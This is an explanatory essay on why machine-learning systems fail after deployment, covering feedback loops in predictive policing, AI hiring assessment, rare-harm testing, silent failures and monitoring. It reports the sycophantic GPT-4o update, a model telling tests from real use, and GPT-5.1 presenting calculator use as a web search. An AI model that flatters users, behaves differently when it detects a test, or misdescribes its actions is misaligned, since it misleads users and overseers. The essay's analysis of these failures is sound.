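Suppose a model gives each of 100 pupils a 40% chance of dropping out, the school helps them, and only 25 drop out. Either the model overestimated the risk or the help kept 15 pupils from leaving. If the help worked but the school assumes the model was wrong and retrains it on these records, the new model will rate similar pupils as lower risk. Those pupils may then lose the help and drop out at the 40% rate the first model predicted.

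To tell the two explanations apart, the school needs to record who received help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a dropout warning system, run by Wisconsin from 2012 to 2023, that lacked such records. It scored pupils in the middle grades using more than 40 facts about them. The system was meant to prompt schools to act, and the state's education department maintained that the scores could lead to help that kept pupils in school. But the department gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did.

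### People who adapt to the rules

People can also change their inputs to get a better result, as defendants might with the COMPAS questionnaire. Friedman and Nissenbaum give an early anecdote about real users who split long computing jobs into short ones so that a scheduler would run them sooner. If a shared computer runs short jobs first, a one-hour job may wait all day, but the same work in twelve five-minute pieces goes to the front of the queue. People who do not know the trick wait longer. Once everyone uses it, the scheduler can no longer separate long jobs from short ones.

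Researchers have measured how people react to AI assessment in hiring. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. Participants who believed that an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human assessor.

One of the studies also included people who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. They rated how analytically they approach tasks at an average of 5.42 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. People therefore presented themselves as more analytical for either kind of assessor, but the increase was more than twice as large for an AI.

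Such differences could affect who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues calculated that 27% of participants would pass a cut-off of 6 only if they expected an AI. They chose that cut-off themselves, but other cut-offs gave similar patterns. Whatever the cut-off, some people would also cross it just because they answered differently on another day, so the effect of expecting an AI is probably smaller than 27%.

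Most of the evidence comes from online participants describing themselves, but the effect also appeared when something was at stake. In one experiment, people ranked eight qualities by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they could join a research pool. They ranked the analytical qualities higher if an algorithm was going to judge them. None of the studies followed people into a job, so they do not show that employers end up with worse staff.

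The participants knew almost nothing about the AI and acted on a belief that AI values analysis over intuition. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked them to think of reasons why their expectations might be wrong. In the notation of performative prediction, the data changed because there was a model, whatever the value of *θ*. An employer could correct for the average exaggeration by retraining on applications from people who knew AI was being used, but it still could not tell from the answers which applicants had exaggerated.

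Keeping the AI secret is a poor solution, because New York City, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that require employers to disclose such assessment, and applicants have good reasons to want to know. Adding human review helps only partly, since the effect shrank but did not disappear when participants heard that an AI would assess them first and a person would make the final decision.

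### Feedback in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they find, and the software uses those records in its next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this process with a simple mathematical model.

Ensign and colleagues imagine one officer, two areas, and an urn with a ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that color. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same color. Suppose she finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. By their standard, a fair division would give B about 52% of the patrols, but they prove that B eventually gets practically all of them. Each visit to B is slightly more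 likely to add a ball than a visit to A, which leads to more visits to B, while crimes in A go unrecorded because nobody is there.

The process also doesn't reliably produce an equal division when both areas have the same crime rate. The long-run division depends on chance and on how many balls of each color were in the urn at the start, so if one area was policed more heavily in the past, that imbalance can persist indefinitely.

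Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California. They began with 609 past incidents in one area and 379 in another, and used survey-based estimates of drug use as the true rates. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with 100%. They also simulated PredPol, a widely used commercial program. Its division of patrols varied greatly between runs and did not settle on the correct split.

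Crimes that residents report lessen the problem, because they enter the records wherever the officer is. But they do not remove it, even if we generously assume that residents of both areas report crime equally well. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation based on Bogotá that drops this assumption. In it, software that learned only from victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely went to the police.

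As a repair, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a share of the crimes officers find in each area equal to that area's share of patrols. Suppose area A gets 90% of patrols and area B gets 10%, and their true crime rates are equal. Officers will find nine crimes in A for every one in B. If the department discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B, it keeps 0.9 of a crime from each on average, so recorded crime is equal in the two areas. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the right division, and a department could do it without changing the software. The method relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues admit is doubtful.

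In this model, patrols change only the records, not the amount of crime. Real patrols may deter offenders, which would lower the count in the area they visit and counteract the loop. The urn model is good evidence that a loop can arise from very small differences, but not of how strong the loop is in any city.

There is much less measured evidence. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomized trial in Los Angeles that compared days when an algorithm chose 20 places to patrol with days when human analysts chose them. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. But the trial did not examine where patrols ended up after long use, when a feedback loop would do most of its harm. The analysts presumably relied on crime records too, so both methods could have shared the same bias.

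Removing the software might not end the feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found similar feedback with predictive software and with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. On average the predictive systems were fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse over several years. When the researchers trained PredPol on all recorded crimes from 2018 and 2019, it drifted toward sending more officers to White neighborhoods, the reverse of what critics had found in Oakland. A city therefore can't assume that its records will produce the same loop as another city's.

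A police department could test its crime-prediction software by sending a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen places for several years. The crimes those officers found would not depend on earlier forecasts, so the department could compare them with the software's predictions. The drawback is that some patrols would go to places with little crime.

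## Why most of these failures are found only after release

Tests before release can miss these failures because they are too short. A police department might need several years of randomly placed patrols to learn that its software was sending officers to the wrong areas, but a test before release may last only a week or two. A test can also have too few users, measure the wrong thing, or be based on the same false assumption as the product. Recruiting more test users does little unless the harm was missed only because it is rare.

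### Harms too rare for the test

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 each week, and its developer tries it out on 10,000 people for a week. If every user runs the same risk *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a test with *n* users includes at least one case is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With 10,000 users this comes to about 9.5%, so the developer would probably see nothing and conclude that the chatbot was safe. Larger tests do better:

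| Users tested for a week | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A harm that affected one in 100,000 of those users each week would affect about 5,000 people a week.

Even when harm occurs during a test, testers may be unable to tell what caused it. Suppose the harm is a mental health crisis, and 3 in 100,000 people would have one in any given week without the chatbot. In a one-week test with 300,000 users, about 9 would have a crisis anyway. If the chatbot caused 3 more, the total would be about 12. Chance alone would produce 12 or more about one time in five, so even this very large test could not show that the chatbot caused the extra crises.

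Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They try to predict such failures by extrapolating from the test queries that come closest to triggering bad behavior. Even a large company can test only so many conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that replays past conversations with a new model. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

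### The GPT-4o update

One of the best-documented failures began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users noticed right away, so rarity does not explain why the failure was found only after release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

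OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

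The new version then went through the company's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions about subjects such as math and coding, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

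OpenAI's own experts also spent time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them felt that its behavior was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Three employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a somewhat different account, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In both accounts, the company went with the good numbers despite the testers' unease.

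OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and admitted that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus. This change in use makes the episode a case of deployment bias as well as a training mistake. Excessive praise is mostly a nuisance to someone writing code, but someone deciding whether to leave a marriage may act on it.

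The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of those updates. OpenAI kept that version to preserve improvements in math, science and coding.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' doubts. That is a fair reading of this launch. But OpenAI has not published how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable such doubts are.

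### Harms nobody measures

OpenAI could have measured sycophancy before the launch, because its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The sycophancy was what Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls an incidental failure, meaning one that the team could have detected with a known measurement it had not set up. Bajaj calls a failure structural if no available signal would reveal it.

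Some more serious problems were also found only after release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but in early 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5 that August, it analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users.

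If the rate was similar earlier in the year, a test with 10,000 ordinary users would have included about seven such people, enough to find if someone had checked their conversations for signs of these symptoms. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, since some people would have had them anyway.

### Tests that share the designers' assumptions

In its A/B test, OpenAI measured something close to sycophancy and counted it as success. Training had rewarded responses that users liked, and the test then measured whether users liked the responses. Both relied on the assumption that what pleases a user is good for her. Where that assumption fails, a more flattering model does better in both. Running the test on more people would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

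*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how evaluators often write their own prompts or choose ones that are likely to cause a particular failure. These tests are useful for checking harms the evaluators already have in mind, but they may miss a new kind of misbehavior, which the developer then discovers only after release. Simulated users can add another assumption, because they tend to be more cooperative than real ones.

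A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as evaluations or real use, the model labeled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of conversations from some traditional tests. A developer who relies on such tests assumes that the model responds to them as it would to ordinary requests, which may be false if the model can distinguish the two.

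### Harms that take time

If a chatbot harms people only after two months of daily use, a one-week test will not detect the harm, however many people take part. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy being told that she is brilliant on the first day and be worse off after hearing it for weeks, and the company cannot detect that later effect from the thumbs-up she gave on the first day.

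The usual tests can also miss failures that emerge over a single long conversation. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. GPT-5, released the same month, was better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, according to Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that compared the two. But Vasan told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

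Replaying old conversations does not fully solve this. OpenAI's method keeps the earlier part of a conversation, which may be long, and has the new model write only the next response. OpenAI found that simulating several responses did not meaningfully improve its estimates. But those estimates measure how often the model misbehaves, and would not show a user changing gradually over weeks.

### Uses that start after release

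A year after introducing its loan scores, the bank in an earlier example began using them to set interest rates. No test before release could have sampled those decisions, because nobody was making them yet. The developer could have tested for the new use, but only by guessing which of many possible uses the bank would adopt.

Improving a model can make its use harder to predict, because people give a more capable model different work. OpenAI warns that past conversations may not match future ones after a major product change, a new tool or an event in the news. In its experiments, though, this shift contributed less to the largest errors than technical differences between the simulation and the real product did. Those experiments compared successive versions of one chatbot, whose users probably kept asking for much the same things, so the results provide little evidence about a product that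 moves from a probation office to a courtroom.

### Failures without an error message

Ordinary software often crashes or returns an error when something goes wrong, but a deployed machine learning system can get worse without giving its developer any such signal. Engineers call this silent failure. A loan model that has started to overestimate everyone's risk still returns a number between 0 and 1, and it does so on time. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that the usual measures, such as speed, availability and error rates, can all look normal while a system's predictions or fairness get worse.

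Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, asked 37 practitioners how they notice such failures. They held seven group discussions at six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. At one retailer, a filter had been discarding a quarter of the data, and the team thought it had taken them a few months to notice. At a financial technology company, someone had changed a setting where data entered the system. The change passed through several stages before it appeared as a rise in false alarms, and tracing it back took the team "a pretty busy two weeks".

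Some of these failures arose in *h*, the step that turns predictions into decisions. Business staff often write the rules for what to do with a model's output. A practitioner at the financial technology company described rule changes that are technically valid but lead to the wrong action. The system keeps running normally, and the software does not flag the mistake. An engineer at a bank estimated that the bank had about a hundred times as many rules as models.

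The outcomes that would expose a bad decision may never appear, as with defendants whom judges keep in jail. Several teams received feedback too late to be useful, or had more urgent work than collecting it. Teams that monitored broadly got many false alarms about harmless changes and found it harder to spot important changes.

These discussions show in detail how a failure can stay hidden, but not how often this happens. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, online groups and personal contacts, and none of the organizations was a hospital or a court.

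In Bajaj's count of 36 publicly documented incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning no alert fired and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as outages, was silent, and they took a median of two hours to detect.

The 53% is a rough figure. Five of the 19 were failures of the evaluation itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labeled all the incidents alone. A second engineer agreed on the type of failure in all 20 cases they both classified, but this check did not cover whether a failure was silent. The incidents come from sources such as court records and the press, so they tend to be severe. At least one, the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, involved an accounting system rather than machine learning.

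Better monitoring tools might catch more of these failures, but there is little evidence that they do. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of those evaluated it in a live system, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

### People with nobody to tell

When software gives no warning, developers depend on people to notice failures and report them. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner told Leest and colleagues. Others relied on "an angry phone call". This can work when the people who see a bad result know whom to call. A team at one bank wanted feedback from customers, but its product gave customers no way to send any.

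Many of the people whom a system harms do not know that it was involved. A rejected loan applicant may never learn that a model scored her, and she can't compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail after a false face recognition match, could complain to a police force and a court, but neither had run the search, and the company that wrote the software was even further removed from her case.

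Chatbot users can press a button to report a problem, but someone who has lost touch with reality may not think anything is wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Because these people were describing a wonderful experience, a complaint system might have filed their messages as praise.

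OpenAI's response times show that the way problems are reported affects how quickly they are fixed. When vocal users complained about flattery in April, the company began a rollback within four days. The less validating GPT-5 arrived in August, about five months after the emails. Part of the difference is because changing how a model responds to delusions is harder than restoring an old version. But the people in most danger were also the least likely to report a fault.

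### What incident records can show

Incident databases seem to confirm that most failures come to light after release. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, classifies 958 of 988 incidents as post-deployment and 22 as pre-deployment. Another classification of the database's reports, which Arcola AI produced with a language model and MIT publishes, also puts only 2% before deployment.

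These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The database's timing category records when a risk arises, not when anyone discovers it. A fault that a developer introduced in training and found two years later could fall into either group, depending on how the report presents it. The database also collects harms, and a system can do little harm before anyone uses it. About half of the incidents are intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. A fraudster's deepfake is a different problem from a tool that fails because its designers misunderstood how a clinic works.

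Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) address the question more directly in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They removed cases of malicious misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes from the database and examined how each of the remaining 480 incidents, from 2020 to 2026, was discovered. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them, or 5%. The other 456 were exposed through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits.

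This is good evidence that outsiders expose most of the failures that become public. It can't show what share of all failures they expose, because companies seldom publish the ones they catch and fix internally. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably underrepresents these failures.

The effect of this selection can be large. Suppose developers build systems with 1,000 serious faults, catch 900 before release, and publish reports on 1% of those, or 9. The other 100 reach the public, and half of them are reported in the news. A database built from these reports would contain 59 faults, 50 of them (85%) found after release, even though only 10% of all the faults reached the public. The real numbers could be better or worse, and no one can tell which from the public record.

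Deployment bias is also hard to distinguish from other faults in news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites several critics who argue that media reports generally lack the technical detail needed to explain what went wrong. A report that a hospital's software missed a sick patient may not reveal whether the model failed to flag her or a nurse had no time to respond.

Medical devices have better records, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI devices it authorizes. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 of these devices and found that 43 (4.8%) were recalled. Half of these recalls came more than 458 days after authorization. Of the 31 devices with reports of usage problems, which include use that differs from what the manufacturer expected, 12 (39%) were recalled,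 compared with 31 of the 872 devices (3.6%) without such reports.

Usage problems are the closest thing in these records to deployment bias, so their link with recalls is suggestive. However, a device with more users will generate more reports of every kind, and most of the recalled products combined software with hardware, which can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The study also can't show how many faults manufacturers fixed before they applied for authorization. It supports the claim that serious problems can take more than a year to surface, but not that most problems surface late.

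### Could the developers have known?

Some critics argue that developers could have foreseen many of these failures and chose not to look. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. Staff argued over whether to allow such uses, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This is evidence that personal use of chatbots did not take the company by surprise in 2025, although such use had grown quickly.

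Medical recalls offer some support for this view. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 182 recalls involving 60 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of FDA clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, which does not require prospective testing on people. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. If validation prevents recalls, testing before release could have found some of these faults. But manufacturers that skip validation may also be careless in other ways, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

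Others hold that some failures appear only in use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. Audits before release cannot prevent them all, and new abilities may lead to kinds of incident that nobody anticipated. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that controlled tests cannot account for real-world dynamics. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. That finding fits both views, since the evaluations might fail because the task is impossible or because developers have not tried hard enough.

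Hindsight also makes warnings look more useful than they were. Suppose a team lists 200 ways its product could cause harm, and five of them happen. Anyone can then find those five on the list and say that the team knew, but before release the team could not have told from the list which five to spend its testing budget on.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate foreseeing a kind of harm from foreseeing how often it will occur. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 would use a web browser as a calculator and present this to the user as a search, which the company calls calculator hacking. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and the company concluded that replaying old conversations would have revealed it before release. Williams and colleagues already knew about the behavior when they forecast how often GPT-5.4 would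 do it, but they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Similarly, OpenAI's staff could foresee in 2020 that some vulnerable people would come to depend on a chatbot, but they could hardly have calculated how many future ChatGPT users would show signs of psychosis or mania. That uncertainty was a reason to start counting as soon as the product was released. The company was still not searching for conversations with these signs when the strange emails arrived in March 2025, about five years after the debate over Replika.

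## Ways to find hidden assumptions earlier, and how well they work

Developers can count some harms only after release, but they can find many false assumptions earlier. Writing the assumptions down takes the least effort and is usually the first method a project uses.

### Stating the context of use

Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) made three suggestions for limiting emergent bias. Designers should anticipate the likely contexts of use and design for them. Where they can't, they should state which contexts the system is suitable for. If the context changes after release, the people who run the system should adapt it, as the medical residents' match did for married couples.

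For a cash machine in a neighborhood where most people cannot read, designers following the first suggestion would use pictures or speech. Under the second, they would tell the bank that customers must be able to read, so that a manager could choose another site. The third would help only after customers had struggled with the machine.

Model cards put the second suggestion into a standard form. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short documents that state a model's intended uses, the uses it does not suit and its measured performance for different groups. A card for North Hospital's infection model might read "for adult inpatients, sensitivity 80%, supports clinical judgment". This card would be accurate but would not have helped ward B. A better card would add that staff must act on at least 87.5% of flags for the hospital to treat 70% of its ill patients. A manager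 could then check the ward's logs to see whether staff act on that many.

Documents can expose only the assumptions that somebody thinks to write down. The French engineers who sent generators to West Africa would probably have listed the right electrical sockets but not how a village would share the bill.

There is little evidence that people consult model cards and similar documents once a system is running. In Leest and colleagues' 2025 group discussions with practitioners, only one of seven groups systematically kept descriptive information about its model, such as a model card. The discussions were about monitoring, so staff may use the cards at other times, such as when choosing a product.

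People who read a warning may not follow it. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had a written warning about COMPAS and still cited the score. Detroit bans warrants that rest only on a face recognition match and a lineup. This ban is more likely to work than a manual that only describes the tool, because it restricts the decision.

An intended-use statement can also protect the company that writes it. A vendor can put "not for sentencing" in the manual, sell its scores to a court system, and point to the manual when a judge uses them to set a prison term. The statement is a more convincing safeguard if the vendor also asks customers how they use the scores and refuses to supply those who ignore the limits.

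### Searching for a false assumption

A team can also search for conditions that make its system fail. Bennaceur and colleagues call their version of this method REAL, and it builds on the relation *D, S ⊨ R*. The team identifies failures, analyzes them, makes a repair, and repeats the process.

Their example is an automated braking system with two parts. An image-recognition model looks for pedestrians, and a controller applies the brakes when the model detects one nearby. The controller serves as the decision function *h*. The requirement is that the car avoids hitting pedestrians, and one domain assumption is that pedestrians are visible.

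To find failures, the team lists what can vary on the road, such as a pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and the weather. A set of rules, called a grammar, combines these into scenarios for a driving simulator. A search program then favors scenarios that lead to collisions, late braking or needless braking.

The team has to decide which failures count against the system. If the car hits someone in fog so thick that nobody should be driving, the scenario is outside the intended conditions, and the team should state that limit. Bennaceur and colleagues judged that 50% fog in the simulator was plausible on a real road, so they counted failures in it.

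They then changed a few conditions at a time and held the rest fixed. With the same weather and clothing contrast, the model detected adults fairly steadily but consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to trigger the brakes. In 50% fog, it missed every child and sometimes detected adults late. Bright clothing caused late braking for an adult at least once.

In the analysis step, the team groups the failures and names the obstacle behind each group. In fog, the assumption that pedestrians are visible is false. The failures with children revealed another hidden assumption, that pedestrians appear large enough in the image for the model to recognize. A child in clear weather is visible and within the car's intended use, so the company could not solve this problem just by telling customers to avoid fog.

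The researchers tried five kinds of repair:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detection model | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Retrain on 1,000 labeled examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Retrain on 50 labeled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
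| Brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| State limits on visibility and on what the system guarantees | Made the promise more precise |

Slower processing, which the researchers blame for the larger model's late braking, is probably not the only cause. The larger model took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimeters in that time.

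The gentle braking worked without any change to the model because the team changed *h*. A carmaker can change *h* by rewriting its own controller, but a company that sells software to hospitals can't dictate how nurses use it.

These results show how the procedure works, but they are weak evidence that it makes systems safer. All the work was done in simulation, and the 1,000 examples came from a dataset made with the same simulator, so the improvement may not carry over to real children. The original fog experiment used only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the retest also used five, a car that still failed 30% of the time would have had about a one-in-six chance of passing them all. No drivers or other outside stakeholders took part, and the researchers did not compare REAL with an ordinary development process that had the same testing budget.

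The search also covers only what the grammar contains. No scenario will include a dog running into the road or a pedestrian falling until somebody adds it to the grammar. Bennaceur and colleagues accept this limit and expect teams to extend the grammar as they learn more.

North Hospital could use the same procedure on its wards. Suppose a nurse has one spare hour per shift and needs ten minutes to check a flag, so she can answer six. If a shift brings seven flags, she answers 86% of them, which is below the required 87.5%. The procedure would replace the vague assumption that staff act on flags with a precise one, that no nurse gets more than six flags in a shift. But this limit would depend on the one hour and the ten minutes, which someone would have to measure on the ward.

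### Trials with real users

A trial with the intended users tests assumptions about *h* directly, and even a small one can reveal common problems. If a screen misleads three users in ten, a test with five users has an 83% chance of including at least one who is misled. The observer also has to notice the problem, which is more likely when watching people work than when only reading their answers.

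Finding out whether a system improves decisions takes many more people. Suppose a hospital treats 60% of its ill patients and hopes a new tool will raise this to 70%. A randomized trial would need about 350 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the tool raised the share only to 62%, the trial would need about 9,300 in each group. It would need even more if the hospital randomized whole wards instead of individual patients, because patients on the same ward share staff.

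Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots is the best evidence that user trials find problems that other tests miss, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted its results.

Trials can also miss hidden assumptions. People may follow a new tool closely at first and then return to their old habits, as Kentucky's judges did within a couple of years, so a short trial can overstate how much they will use it. A trial also has to recruit people who resemble the eventual users, including those who are short of time. If North Hospital tried its model only in ward A, where staff act on 90% of flags, it would expect to treat 72% of ill patients in every ward but would treat only 24% in ward B.

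### Running a model silently

Before using a model, an organization can run it silently on live data, recording its predictions without showing them to staff and later comparing them with what happened. This is a good test of assumptions about equipment and incoming cases. It would show a clinic how many of its photographs a model rejects, or a hospital how many alerts to expect each day. Before any nurse had to respond to an alert, Michigan's hospital could have learned that the new sepsis model would flag about 51 patients a day.

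The timing of each prediction matters as much as its accuracy. To avoid the problem with Epic's original sepsis model, a hospital should count only predictions made before clinicians order tests or drugs for suspected sepsis.

A silent run gives no information about *h* or performative effects, because nobody acts on the output. A bank that silently tests a new loan model won't learn whether higher interest rates cause more defaults, and it still won't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

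### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives the system to a small group first and expands only if the results are good. This tests the whole chain, including *h*, and limits how many people a failure can harm. A hospital can learn more by choosing the first wards at random, because it can then compare them fairly with the wards still waiting. Volunteer wards will probably have keen managers and enough nurses, which would make the comparison less fair.

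The developer should decide in advance which results would stop a rollout from expanding. Otherwise, a bad sign is easy to explain away when a launch date is close and most of the numbers look good. The developer also needs to measure the right thing. OpenAI first gave its sycophantic GPT-4o update to a small group, but counted the group's approval in the update's favor.

Some harms appear only at full scale, like the jams that a popular traffic app can cause, and others take years to appear, like the feedback loop in predictive policing. A developer can look for slow harms by keeping a few areas or customers on the old system for longer as a comparison, although that delays any benefits for them.

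### Changing the screen

Suresh and Guttag suggest showing how uncertain a prediction is. This might help in courts like Kentucky's, where the labels "moderate" and "high" affected judges even when the scores were almost the same. A screen could mark scores near the cutoff between the two labels as borderline, but the Kentucky studies did not test this.

Better information would not help the nurses in ward B, who are short of time.

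A hospital can also use the software's screen to find out which assumption is false. When a nurse passes over a flag, the screen could prompt her to say whether she had no time, thought the flag was wrong, or knew that a doctor was already treating the patient. The first answer suggests hiring more staff, the second suggests improving the model, and the third may mean that nothing is wrong. However, people soon learn which answer ends the questions, as Kentucky's judges did with "flight risk". The hospital might get more careful answers if it asked about only a random tenth of the ignored flags.

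### What to monitor after release

Some assumptions will become false after deployment, whatever a team tests beforehand. Monitoring can detect this if the organization records what the model predicted, what people did in response and what happened next, and links the three records for each case.

Of the seven groups in Leest and colleagues' discussions, six tracked summary figures for predictions, four tracked actions and four tracked outcomes. Only one, at a financial technology company, tracked all three, and it was also the only one the researchers rated as advanced in monitoring. The sample is small, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

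Many monitoring tools instead check for input drift, a change in the mix of cases that reach a model. They compare recent inputs with older ones and raise an alarm if the difference is large. They cannot detect a change in *h*, which leaves the inputs the same. Suppose ward B once had enough nurses to act on 90% of its flags, then lost half its nurses. The patients and predictions would look the same as before, so the tool would raise no alarm while the number of ill patients treated fell from 36 to 12.

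Input alarms also go off when nothing is wrong. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a website where visits from younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people shop, so that the model needs retraining. A fault in the data pipeline may also have corrupted the records. The alarm is the same in all three cases, and an engineer has to look outside the model to tell them apart.

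A tool that checks 40 inputs a day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, will produce about 12 false alarms a month. The financial technology company reduced false alarms by responding only when several signals changed together, such as missing data and a shift in predictions. That helps with broken data, but neither signal would change if the nurses stopped answering flags.

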